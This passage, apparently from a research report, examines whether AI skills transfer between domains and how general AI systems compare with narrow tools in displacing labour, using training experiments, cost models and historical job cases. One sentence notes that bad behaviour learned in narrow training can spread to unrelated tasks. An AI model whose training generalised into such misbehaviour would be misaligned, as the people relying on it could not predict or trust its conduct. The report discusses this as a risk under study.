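Earlier AI safety research distinguished two ways a system can acquire skills. In a task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately, much as engineers had to design a different appliance for each use of electricity. In a generalisation-based approach, a system learns from broad experience and can then take on new tasks with little or no further training. The generalisation-based approach works well in Epoch's deep world. In the contingent world, developers are in effect following the task-based approach inside a single model. Customers would see one product that does hundreds of things and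 might call it general, but developers would have to do substantial work to adapt it to each new task.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic invested in coding agents and did not get exceptional mathematical ability as a by-product. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on practice tasks for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy these tasks if skill in one industry brought skill in others. Epoch admits that this isn't decisive either, because the specialised practice may turn out to help elsewhere.

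Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained for, and checking whether the scores still follow the general factor. The three psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to language models come close to this. Scores on them correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts, but the tests also measured abilities that the standard benchmarks missed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced another candidate, a complex board game that tests whether a model improves with repeated attempts, and reported that models struggle to do so. With any such test, outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. Tests that leading models fail also attract more attention than tests they pass, which makes models look more limited than they are.

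### Does training in one skill improve others?

Training experiments avoid much of this uncertainty because researchers choose what the model learns. The skills are separate if training on mathematics improves only mathematics, and they are a single ability if it improves everything equally.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models trained to reason. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas, and the training method predicted which ones had. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Some copies learned by fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward when the final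 answer was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For fine-tuning, it shows the copy that did better at mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
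| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made the model better at mathematics, science and planning. Fine-tuning made it worse at programming, conversation and instruction-following, while reinforcement learning improved programming and conversation and left instruction-following about the same. Huan and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed the model's responses much more than reinforcement learning had, even on questions unrelated to mathematics, and think it overwrote some of what the model already knew. Transfer therefore depends on how developers train a model as well as on how closely two skills are related.

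Experiments from 2026 show that transfer is also uneven. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples of either mathematics or open-ended conversation. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, and a second model trained on human preferences scored the replies in conversation.

Mathematics practice raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, though the problems contained almost no programming. Conversation practice raised it to 82.3% and improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics practice did. But conversation practice improved open-ended conversation much more than mathematics practice did. On a test that compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, the score rose from 4.3% to 29.9% with mathematics practice and to 61.2% with conversation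 practice. Another model had trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, but scored only 30.3%, so more practice on such questions did not make up for the lack of conversation practice.

A model can improve on a test just by learning to present its answers properly. Yin and colleagues checked for this on one set of mathematics problems and found that most of the gain came from better reasoning. They also found that training on about 1,000 mathematics problems was enough for most of the improvement in both mathematics and programming. So few mathematics problems can hardly teach a model to program. More likely, the model had already learned much about programming from its original training text, and practice in mathematics made it better at working through a problem step by step. If so, these experiments show that many tasks benefit from the same habit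 of careful reasoning, but not that a model can acquire knowledge of a field it has never read about.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained models in one domain and calculated the minimum accuracy they could statistically guarantee in each of the others. Training in mathematics raised this minimum in every other domain, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. Training in the other domains did little for mathematics or made it slightly worse. The most isolated skill was turning plain-language questions into database queries.

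*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that the benefit to other domains varies sharply with the domain a model trains on. It proposes a training schedule that favours the domains that transfer best. Such a schedule would be pointless if all skills were one ability, because any domain would do, or if they were entirely separate, because nothing would transfer.

These results don't fully fit either of Epoch's worlds. They fit better with the idea that tasks draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, some of which, such as step-by-step reasoning, are useful almost everywhere. However, Huan and Yin tested small models, and larger ones may transfer more.

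### Which jobs and dangerous skills would come first?

The ECI formula can show how the two explanations differ. Suppose reviewing contracts has a difficulty of 140, solving problems in a chemistry laboratory has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should succeed at 50% of the contract tasks and 12% of the chemistry tasks. Its developer then trains it only on contracts until it succeeds at 88% of them, which corresponds to a capability of 150. Its success rate on the chemistry tasks should also rise to 50% if there is only one ability, but stay at 12% if the skills are separate.

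If general capability were a single ability, AI systems would become able to do jobs in order of their difficulty for a machine, which may be quite different from their difficulty for a person. Occupations nobody had targeted would become automatable at about the same time as those companies had spent billions on. A translator who retrained for another job of similar difficulty would gain little time. Dangerous skills would follow the same order. A developer could not raise its model's general ability without also raising its ability to help with a weapon, so a rising general score would be a useful warning of dangerous skills.

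If general capability were many separate skills, the order in which AI systems acquired them would depend mainly on money and data. Developers would start with work, such as programming, that has a large wage bill, plenty of recorded examples and results that are easy to check. A small trade with few written records might not be automated for years, even if its tasks were easy. Dangerous skills with no commercial use would arrive late or not at all, unless somebody trained for them deliberately. Dangerous skills that are also commercially useful could arrive earlier. For example, a company that wants its software secure will pay for a model that finds flaws in code, and attackers can use the same skill. This may help to explain why cyber skill has at times been ahead of the general trend.

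A general score would be a poor warning in this case, so evaluators would need separate tests for each dangerous field. Epoch AI already publishes versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch had to add 34 to build the cyber version. These indices can reveal a sudden jump in one field. But Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace, so they can't show whether some fields advance faster than others over the long run. That comparison would help to decide between the two explanations.

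The evidence so far on paid work is closer to the single-ability prediction, at least for tasks that benchmarks cover. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate professional work or multi-step work with software, and they did not form a factor of their own. Models that did well on academic tests generally did well on these too. When Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks, using three factors instead of one reduced the error by an amount equal to about 4% of the variation in scores. That result came from the statistical methods that predicted best, and one factor did better with a different class of methods. A general score is therefore a reasonable first guess at how a model will do on a new test of office work, though it leaves something out. It is unclear from Zhu's data whether models do well on both kinds of test because of a shared ability or because developers trained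 them for both.

Even if skills are separate, Epoch expects that developers could keep improving models across the board as long as they had enough data and computing power. But they would have to pay for improvements in each skill separately, so a fall in investment would soon slow the spread to new occupations. If skills overlap, as the training experiments suggest, paying to improve one skill would also partly improve others. Many kinds of work that consist mostly of reasoning through written problems would then become automatable together, while work that depends on judging an open-ended conversation would still need its own investment.

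Overlap between skills also makes it harder to leave dangerous ones out. A developer that never trains its model on weapons may still train it in chemistry, planning and troubleshooting, all of which a weapons project needs. Bad behaviour can also spread from narrow training to unrelated tasks.

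## Why might a general system replace labour faster than narrow tools?

The most direct reason to expect a general system to replace labour faster is that it can take on small tasks that would never repay the cost of a tool built for them. Economic models suggest two more reasons, which apply to any set of machines that covers most of the work. Fewer tasks that still need humans remain to slow production, and people who lose one kind of work have fewer other kinds to move into. But narrow tools often become reliable enough to use sooner, so they could start replacing labour earlier.

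### The cost of adding one more task

A company has a reason to automate a task when the saving in labour costs exceeds the cost of the system. Suppose a large company has 1,000 tasks that AI could do. Over the life of a system, automating 100 of these tasks would save $5 million each, and automating the other 900 would save $200,000 each. The company can buy narrow tools for $1 million per task, or adapt a general system for $20,000 per task.

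| | Narrow tools | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks worth automating | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour cost saved | $500 million | $680 million |
| Cost of tools or adaptation | $100 million | $20 million |
| Net saving, before the general system's development cost | $400 million | $660 million |

The general system automates ten times as many tasks but replaces only 36% more labour, measured by cost, because the most valuable tasks were already worth building narrow tools for. Counting tasks can therefore overstate how much more labour a general system replaces.

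Someone also has to pay to develop the general system. If that costs $5 billion, no single company of this kind could justify it, because the general system is worth $260 million more to each company than narrow tools are. At least 20 such companies would have to share the development cost before they came out ahead.

Breadth matters in this example only because it makes each further task cheap to automate. If a coding agent could write reliable narrow tools for $20,000 each, the company would automate the same 1,000 tasks with 1,000 narrow tools.

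### Evidence from computer vision

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated such costs for computer vision (software that interprets images). They identified 414 visual tasks, such as inspecting products for damage, in American businesses outside farming. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker has to be, then calculated what a system of that accuracy would cost over five years. They counted a task as worth automating if the system cost less than the workers' time.

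The simplest example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. A system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The standard estimate for engineering alone is $1.77 million to build a system and $243,000 a year to maintain it. A bakery would need just over 200 bakers for the saved wages to cover those costs.

Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in these businesses. If each company built its own systems, the tasks worth automating would account for only 23% of that pay. The share was 49% when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team. Under the standard costs, it was 88% if one system per task served the whole American economy. Costs had to fall by a large multiple before each further share of the work was worth automating, so a fifty-fold cut like the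 one in the example above would make a large difference.

The 88% figure still assumes a separate narrow tool for each task, shared by every company. It shows that spreading a fixed cost over more work makes much more automation worthwhile. A general system spreads its cost over different tasks as well as different companies, so it should also make more automation worthwhile, but Svanberg and colleagues did not test this.

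They also doubted that vendors could reach such a scale quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images. Vendors would have to persuade thousands of companies to buy a separate service for each task, and companies may not want to share the data needed to train it. A general product needs less selling, because a customer who has bought it for one task already has it for the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. This shows that a general product can reach a very large market, although weekly use is far from automating a job.

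Data may be a more lasting obstacle. One manufacturer wanted a system to recognise its spare parts in customers' photographs, and Svanberg and colleagues thought developers of general models were unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts. They expected language to carry over between contexts better than vision, though companies would still have to teach a model about their own products. This obstacle has probably shrunk since 2024, because a company can often put such information in the model's instructions instead of retraining the model.

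Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article by members of the same team, predicts that automation will come in two phases. Companies first quickly automate the tasks that are already worth the cost. Progress then slows because automating the remaining tasks requires much cheaper systems or new ways of selling them. A general system that costs little to adapt could shorten this second phase, which is the clearest way breadth might make automation faster.

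However, a low adaptation cost is of little use if the result isn't accurate enough. A follow-up paper, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), covers the case where companies can automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Raising accuracy from good to near-perfect can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy in the first place, so partial automation was often the cheapest choice, even where full automation was technically possible. When each company built its own systems, about 11% of pay for visual tasks was worth automating, most of it through partial automation. When companies shared a system, that percentage rose sharply, and those that adopted it usually automated most of the task.

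If the 900 small tasks in the earlier example required near-perfect accuracy, and the cost of adapting the system rose to $300,000 per task as a result, only the original 100 tasks would be worth automating. In that case, the system's capability level rather than its breadth would limit automation.

Some adaptation costs are also easy to miss. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that summarises client meetings, drafts follow-up emails and updates records, doing in seconds what used to take an adviser half an hour. The tool relies on data pipelines that meet regulatory requirements, procedures for managing the model's risks and a group of specialists who oversee it. A company that counted only the price of the model would greatly underestimate the cost of the tool.

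### What the remaining human tasks do to output

If a consultant takes ten hours to write a report, and software then does nine hours of that work instantly, the consultant can finish ten reports in the time one used to take. More generally, if software instantly does a share *s* of the work, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level, which is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

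Increasing the automated share of a consultant's work from 90% to 99% raises the maximum output per consultant tenfold. If demand for reports stayed the same, a firm with 100 consultants would need ten at 90% automation and one at 99%. If lower prices led customers to want ten times as many reports, the firm would keep all 100 consultants at 90% automation.

Narrow tools could in principle cover 99% of a job, but the work they leave is likely to be a mixture of short, irregular tasks, such as chasing a missing signature, and few of these would justify building a separate tool. A general system could take on these tasks sooner because it takes little work to adapt. But breadth is not enough if a person still has to approve every result. If checking takes 5% of the original time, output per worker can rise at most twentyfold, and only more autonomy would raise that limit.

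The consultant can put every freed hour into the remaining work, but workers across a whole economy can't always do the same. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, assumes by default that workers move freely from automated tasks to the others. Bottlenecks are worse when workers can't move, or when doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks "weak links" and give a formula for how much they limit output. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

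(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. When it is below one, every task is essential, and no amount of the others can make up for leaving one out. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate.

| Share of costs automated | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
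|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The results for σ = 0.5 match the consultant's formula, but for a different reason. Jones and Tonetti hold the labour and equipment used for the other tasks fixed, while the consultant moves time between tasks.

Their estimates of how much AI would raise output are surprisingly small. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. They classify half of all paid labour, or a third of the economy, as cognitive work that a remote worker could do on a computer. Automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth. Jones (2026) gives an everyday example of the problem in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can do a mathematical operation almost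 instantly, but a person still has to decide which operation is worth doing.

Jones and Tonetti also estimated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated. About 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. This suggests that extending machines to more tasks matters more than improving them at the same ones. The evidence is weak because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks automated in each period. When they halved its estimate of the pace of automation, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The finding also covers machines of every kind together, so it is not direct evidence about a single broad system.

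Weak links may not be permanent. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve without limit as data accumulates. When tasks substitute poorly for each other, companies in the model direct more capital to the tasks with the least data, because those are holding up production. All tasks are eventually automated. This conclusion depends on the assumption that more data can always make a machine better at any task, which may not be true of work that people value because a person does it.

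### How bottlenecks can raise pay

A bottleneck can make the remaining workers more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

A lawyer might spend half the day reviewing documents and half on strategy, with the quality of each task proportional to the time spent on it. If half a day gives a quality of 0.4, and the quality of the service is the product of the two, the service has a quality of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Software then takes over the documents with a quality of only 0.3. The lawyer can now spend the whole day on strategy, where quality rises to 0.8. The service improves by 50%, to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, even though the software is worse than the lawyer at reviewing documents.

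Automating the documents also makes strategy harder to automate. To improve the service, software would now need a quality above 0.8 at strategy, whereas before it only had to beat the lawyer's 0.4. The client might still accept something worse if it were cheap enough.

Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise labour income by making the remaining tasks more valuable. They also find that automation may be worthwhile only if companies automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. This would favour a general system that can do all of those tasks, and it could lead to sudden job losses after a period in which workers seemed to benefit.

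Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a well-known 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. Gans and Goldfarb argue that adding up exposed tasks in this way overstates displacement when the tasks in a job depend on each other. Two jobs may have the same share of exposed tasks, but only one may retain a bottleneck that makes its workers more valuable.

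In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. This can work only while customers want much more of the service and the AI system can't do the last 10%. The second condition is less likely to last with a general system, since its developer may extend it to those tasks without building a new tool.

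### Where displaced workers can go

Economists usually analyse what happens to workers after a machine takes over their task with the task model. In this model, people and machines can each do certain tasks, and companies use whichever is cheaper for each one. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop the model, and *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews the theory and evidence.

For example, a machine that costs $12 an hour and processes 60 invoices an hour costs 20 cents per invoice. A worker who earns $30 an hour and processes 30 invoices an hour costs $1 per invoice. The company would use the machine, and the worker could compete only by accepting less than $6 an hour.

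Automation of this kind has opposing effects on pay. Displaced workers look for other work, which lowers pay in the tasks they can move to. But lower prices can increase demand, as in the earlier example of the translation agency, and companies may create new tasks that people do better than machines. The section "What have narrow tools done to jobs?" covers the historical record.

Even workers who quickly find another job can end up earning less. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, point out that some jobs pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Companies have the most to gain from automating those jobs, so the people who lose them often have to accept lower pay.

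A clerk displaced by a narrow invoicing tool can move into customer service, scheduling or a task that didn't exist before, but a general system may be able to do those jobs too. In the past, people could do a new task for years before anybody built a machine for it. If adapting an existing general system takes an afternoon, a company may give the new task to the system from the start, so new tasks would no longer guarantee new work for people.

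This argument holds only if the system can do the jobs displaced workers would move to, with an acceptable number of mistakes and at a lower cost than a person whose wage has already fallen. If the system is broad but unreliable, those workers could still move to many other jobs.

### Pay when machines can do almost everything

Growiec argues in *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021) that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for people to do the remaining steps, while automating the whole task reduces demand for people. As automation progresses, it could therefore raise pay for years and then lower it. Korinek and Suh find this pattern across the whole economy in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where total wages rise with automation and then fall, even though output continues to grow.

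One illustration has ten times as much machine capacity as labour. A simplified version has one worker and machines with the combined capacity of ten people, and production needs every task in fixed proportions. The worker alone can produce one unit of output.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Worker's pay | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
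| 90% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | 10 |

Until about 91% of tasks are automated, there are more machines than the automated tasks require, so an extra machine is worth nothing. The worker receives all the income because the worker's time is the only scarce input. Above 91%, the machines are fully occupied and the worker has time to spare, so the worker takes on some tasks that machines can also do. An hour of the worker's time is now worth no more than an hour of machine time. The worker's pay falls back to its original level, while output is eleven times higher than at the start.

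In Korinek and Suh's version, tasks can substitute for each other a little, so total wages peak and decline more gradually. The turning point also depends on the number of machines. In the simplified version, if there were enough machines to do the work of 100 people, the worker's pay would keep rising until machines could do 99% of tasks. Building more machines can therefore delay the fall in pay, but if machines can do everything people can, no bottleneck remains to keep wages high.

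Average pay in the remaining jobs can also be a poor measure of how workers are doing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that total labour income can collapse near full automation while average pay per remaining job holds steady or rises. For example, if 100 jobs paying $50,000 each are reduced to two paying $100,000 each, average pay doubles, but total pay falls by 96%, from $5 million to $200,000.

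AI systems might not take every job they could do. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an argument that most jobs would survive AGI because automating them would not be worth the trouble. This could happen if computing power remained scarce. If an hour of computing were worth $500 in drug research and $20 in answering a small hotel's telephone, its owner would choose the research and leave the telephone to a person. But the receptionist would have little bargaining power. If the receptionist's wage rose above what the computing was worth elsewhere, the hotel could outbid the laboratory, and cheaper computing would lower that limit on wages.

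### Why narrow tools may come first

A system can be broad long before it is reliable enough to replace anyone, because its developers can't refine and test it for every possible use. Developers of a narrow tool can collect examples of one task, find the common errors and test the tool until it is good enough. Waymo's car, for instance, is highly autonomous but only drives.

Hasan and colleagues describe a trade-off between generality and accuracy. For a given amount of technical and organisational complexity, a model can cover more kinds of task only by being less accurate at each. They expect specialised systems to have the advantage in high-stakes work within one field, and general ones to be good enough for broad, low-risk work. Their charts show this trade-off as curves based on an assumed formula, not on measurements.

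A more complex model can be better at both specialised tasks and other tasks. BloombergGPT, a language model trained mainly on Bloomberg's financial data, was more accurate on financial tasks than general models such as GPT-3, but did less well outside finance. OpenAI's later general model, GPT-4, then outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks. Narrow systems may therefore be ahead at any given time but lose their lead to the next general model. GPT-4 was also larger and trained on more varied data with more computing power, so its better results were not due to breadth alone.

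Narrow tools could still account for much of the displacement even if their lead is temporary. In the 1,000-task example, the 100 tasks that justify a narrow tool represent 74% of the labour cost at stake. If reliable narrow tools for those tasks arrived five years before a general system, most of the automation would happen without the general system, which would speed up only the remaining 26%.

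Companies can also reorganise work so that it requires less breadth. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory in which people and machines differ in the range of problems they can solve and in how well they tolerate working faster. In this theory, companies choose how to divide production into steps and who or what does each one. A company that can't get a machine to do a craftsman's whole job may be able to divide the job into steps simple enough for several narrow machines.

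Economists disagree widely about how fast AI will change the economy. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Other economists consider explosive growth possible if AI automates research as well as production. These forecasts of output don't settle what will happen to jobs, but they reflect different views of how quickly machines will take on new tasks and how much the remaining tasks will matter.

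In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the average rate for American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth could become explosive around 2060, provided that no task remains out of reach. In the slower simulation, whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3% makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. The results over that period depend instead on how quickly companies extend machines to the tasks machines can do.

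## What have narrow tools done to jobs?

Narrow tools have taken over many tasks but eliminated very few whole occupations. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. According to a Fox News account of the paper, another 32 disappeared because demand fell and five because a technology became obsolete. Bessen gives boarding-house keepers as an example of falling demand and telegraph operators as an example of obsolete technology.

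An elevator operator's job was close to a single task, and little of it remained once passengers could press a button for their floor. But counting only the occupations that disappeared leaves out those that shrank, even an occupation that loses four-fifths of its workers. Bessen mentions that telephone operators and typesetters became fewer.

Partial automation can increase the number of jobs. During the nineteenth century, machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth greatly increased demand. When each yard needs only 2% of the labour it once did, output must grow fiftyfold to keep the number of jobs steady.

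Desktop publishing software in the 1980s let graphic designers lay out pages themselves instead of sending drawings to a typesetter and waiting for corrections. Typesetting became a small part of the designer's job, and employment of typesetters fell while employment of designers rose.

Bessen also compared occupations across the American economy from 1980 to 2013. An occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7% a year faster than it would have without computers, but it grew more slowly if other workers in the same industry used them. The net gain was about 0.45% a year. These are correlations, and employers may have bought more computers for occupations that were already growing.

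### Telephone operators

Until the late 1910s, operators at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, connected every local call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers connect calls themselves by dialing. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and local newspapers to find out when each city changed over. Their main sample has 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 changed over by 1940. A city of this size usually changed over all at once, so the researchers could compare how employment changed afterward with how it changed in cities that still had manual exchanges.

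The number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. (Feigenbaum and Gross studied white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, who held most of these jobs in 1920.) Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This work was more complex, and the women who did it tended to be older and more experienced.

The national total fell much less, because the telephone network was growing. The industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when nearly a third of AT&T's telephones had dials. In 1940, when 60% had dials, the industry still employed 153,000.

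Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who already had these jobs by linking about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They used family trees from a genealogy website because many of the women had changed their surnames when they married. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were 8 percentage points (about one-third) less likely to still be operators. The effect is smaller than the fall in jobs because up to 40% of operators left every year anyway. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working. Operators of all ages who had a job were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

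Women who reached working age after the change did better. Operator jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points as a share of young women's jobs, while waitressing jobs rose by 0.8 points and typing and secretarial jobs by 0.5. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the share of young women with a job rose by 0.03 percentage points, while the number of operator jobs lost was equal to 0.66% of all young women. But the 95% margin of error is more than 0.8 points in either direction, so the result is also consistent with a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. The growth in other occupations is better evidence that young women found other work.

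### Industrial robots

Factory robots that weld, paint or move parts have affected many occupations at once. *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, relates changes in employment and pay after 1990 to robot exposure across 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. It measures exposure using data on robot use in 19 industries. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

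According to MIT News, each robot replaced about 3.3 workers nationally between 1990 and 2007. MIT Sloan puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. Losses were larger in the places that installed the robots, at 5.6 workers per robot according to NBER's *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), which summarizes an earlier version of the study. Other areas can gain from cheaper goods without losing factory jobs.

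Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the zones most exposed to robots had not followed different trends before 1990, and that the effect of robots was separate from the effects of Chinese imports, offshoring and other computer equipment. This makes it more likely that robots caused the losses. The national figure is less certain than the local one, and they caution that net effects are hard to measure.

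The study counts robots and jobs, not tasks, so it can't show how much of any worker's job the robots covered. A factory may have dismissed a welder because a robot did all the welder's work, or because one welder with robots could do the work of several. Employment in a zone also includes people who never worked near a robot, such as staff at a café that lost customers when a factory cut jobs. Even so, the results show that narrow tools can reduce employment across an area without eliminating any occupation.

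### Translators

In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared 695 American local labour markets after Google Translate became a phone app in 2010. The app was free and became available everywhere at once. Translator employment declined in areas where more people used it. Areas with little work for translators might have turned to the app for that reason, so they also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates differences in use that have other causes, and found the same result. They also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations.

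The national figures seem to show the opposite. According to the OECD, the number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled over 20 years, and advances in machine translation did not replace their work between 2015 and 2019. Both can be true if demand for translation is growing quickly, because a tool can then do a large share of the new work while the number of translators still rises.

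The translation app did only part of a translator's job. It could produce a rough translation, but a person still had to correct anything that mattered, and interpreters in hospitals and courts did a different kind of work. The OECD reports a concern that the shift towards correcting machine output may lower pay.

The number of translators has dropped markedly over the past five years, and their share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Chatbots that translate well arrived during this period, so they, rather than narrow tools, may have caused some of the recent drop.

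### Radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. By then, the Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. IntuitionLabs, a vendor, now puts the number at over 1,100. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025.

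Hundreds of tools together still cover only part of a radiologist's job. The law firm Reed Smith points out that they cluster around a few common findings, such as strokes and lung nodules. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarises the Works in Progress article, adds that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and teaching. Even if software did all the interpretation instantly, a radiologist could handle at most 56% more cases, so hospitals would need just as many radiologists if the number of cases rose by that much.

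The tools are also less useful in practice than in tests. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals whose data they weren't trained on, and only 48% of radiologists use AI. In a 2024 survey reported by Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% thought their accuracy met expectations. One radiologist complained of having to make more decisions every day because of AI, and each false alarm gives the radiologist an extra task.

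These figures don't prove that AI has raised demand for radiologists, because the population is also ageing, doctors order more scans, and training programmes have not kept up. Without the software, the shortage might have been worse and pay even higher.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo's cars do almost everything a taxi driver does during a trip, with nobody behind the wheel. In October 2026 the company operated in 15 American metropolitan areas and completed more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. In May 2024 it completed about 50,000 a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

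The cars drive only within set areas. When the service opened to passengers in San Diego on 1 September, it covered about 50 square miles. Fleet sizes vary widely between cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco but only dozens in Denver.

Waymo's ride counts are a poor measure of lost jobs. If a full-time driver completes 100 paid rides a week, 500,000 weekly rides are the work of 5,000 drivers. But some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, and people still clean, charge and repair the cars. A study like the one on telephone operators could compare drivers' work in cities before and after Waymo arrived, but the figures so far measure only the service's growth.

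### When does a narrow tool remove a job?

The cases suggest that a narrow tool removes a job when the job consists almost entirely of one task, and otherwise changes it. This is partly true by definition, since nobody pays a person to do a job that a machine does completely and more cheaply. The tool's autonomy, also listed in the table, matters as much as how much of the job it covers. A dial exchange connected calls without anyone approving each one, whereas a radiologist usually still has to read the scan.

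| Tool | What it left for people to do | Does a person check each result? | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic elevator | Almost nothing | No | The occupation disappeared |
| Dial telephone | Long-distance calls, enquiries, emergencies | No | 50–80% fewer young operators in cities that switched |
| Google Translate | Correction, interpreting | Usually, for professional work | Fewer translators where use was higher |
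| Radiology software | Most findings, patients, teaching | Usually | Demand for radiologists kept growing |
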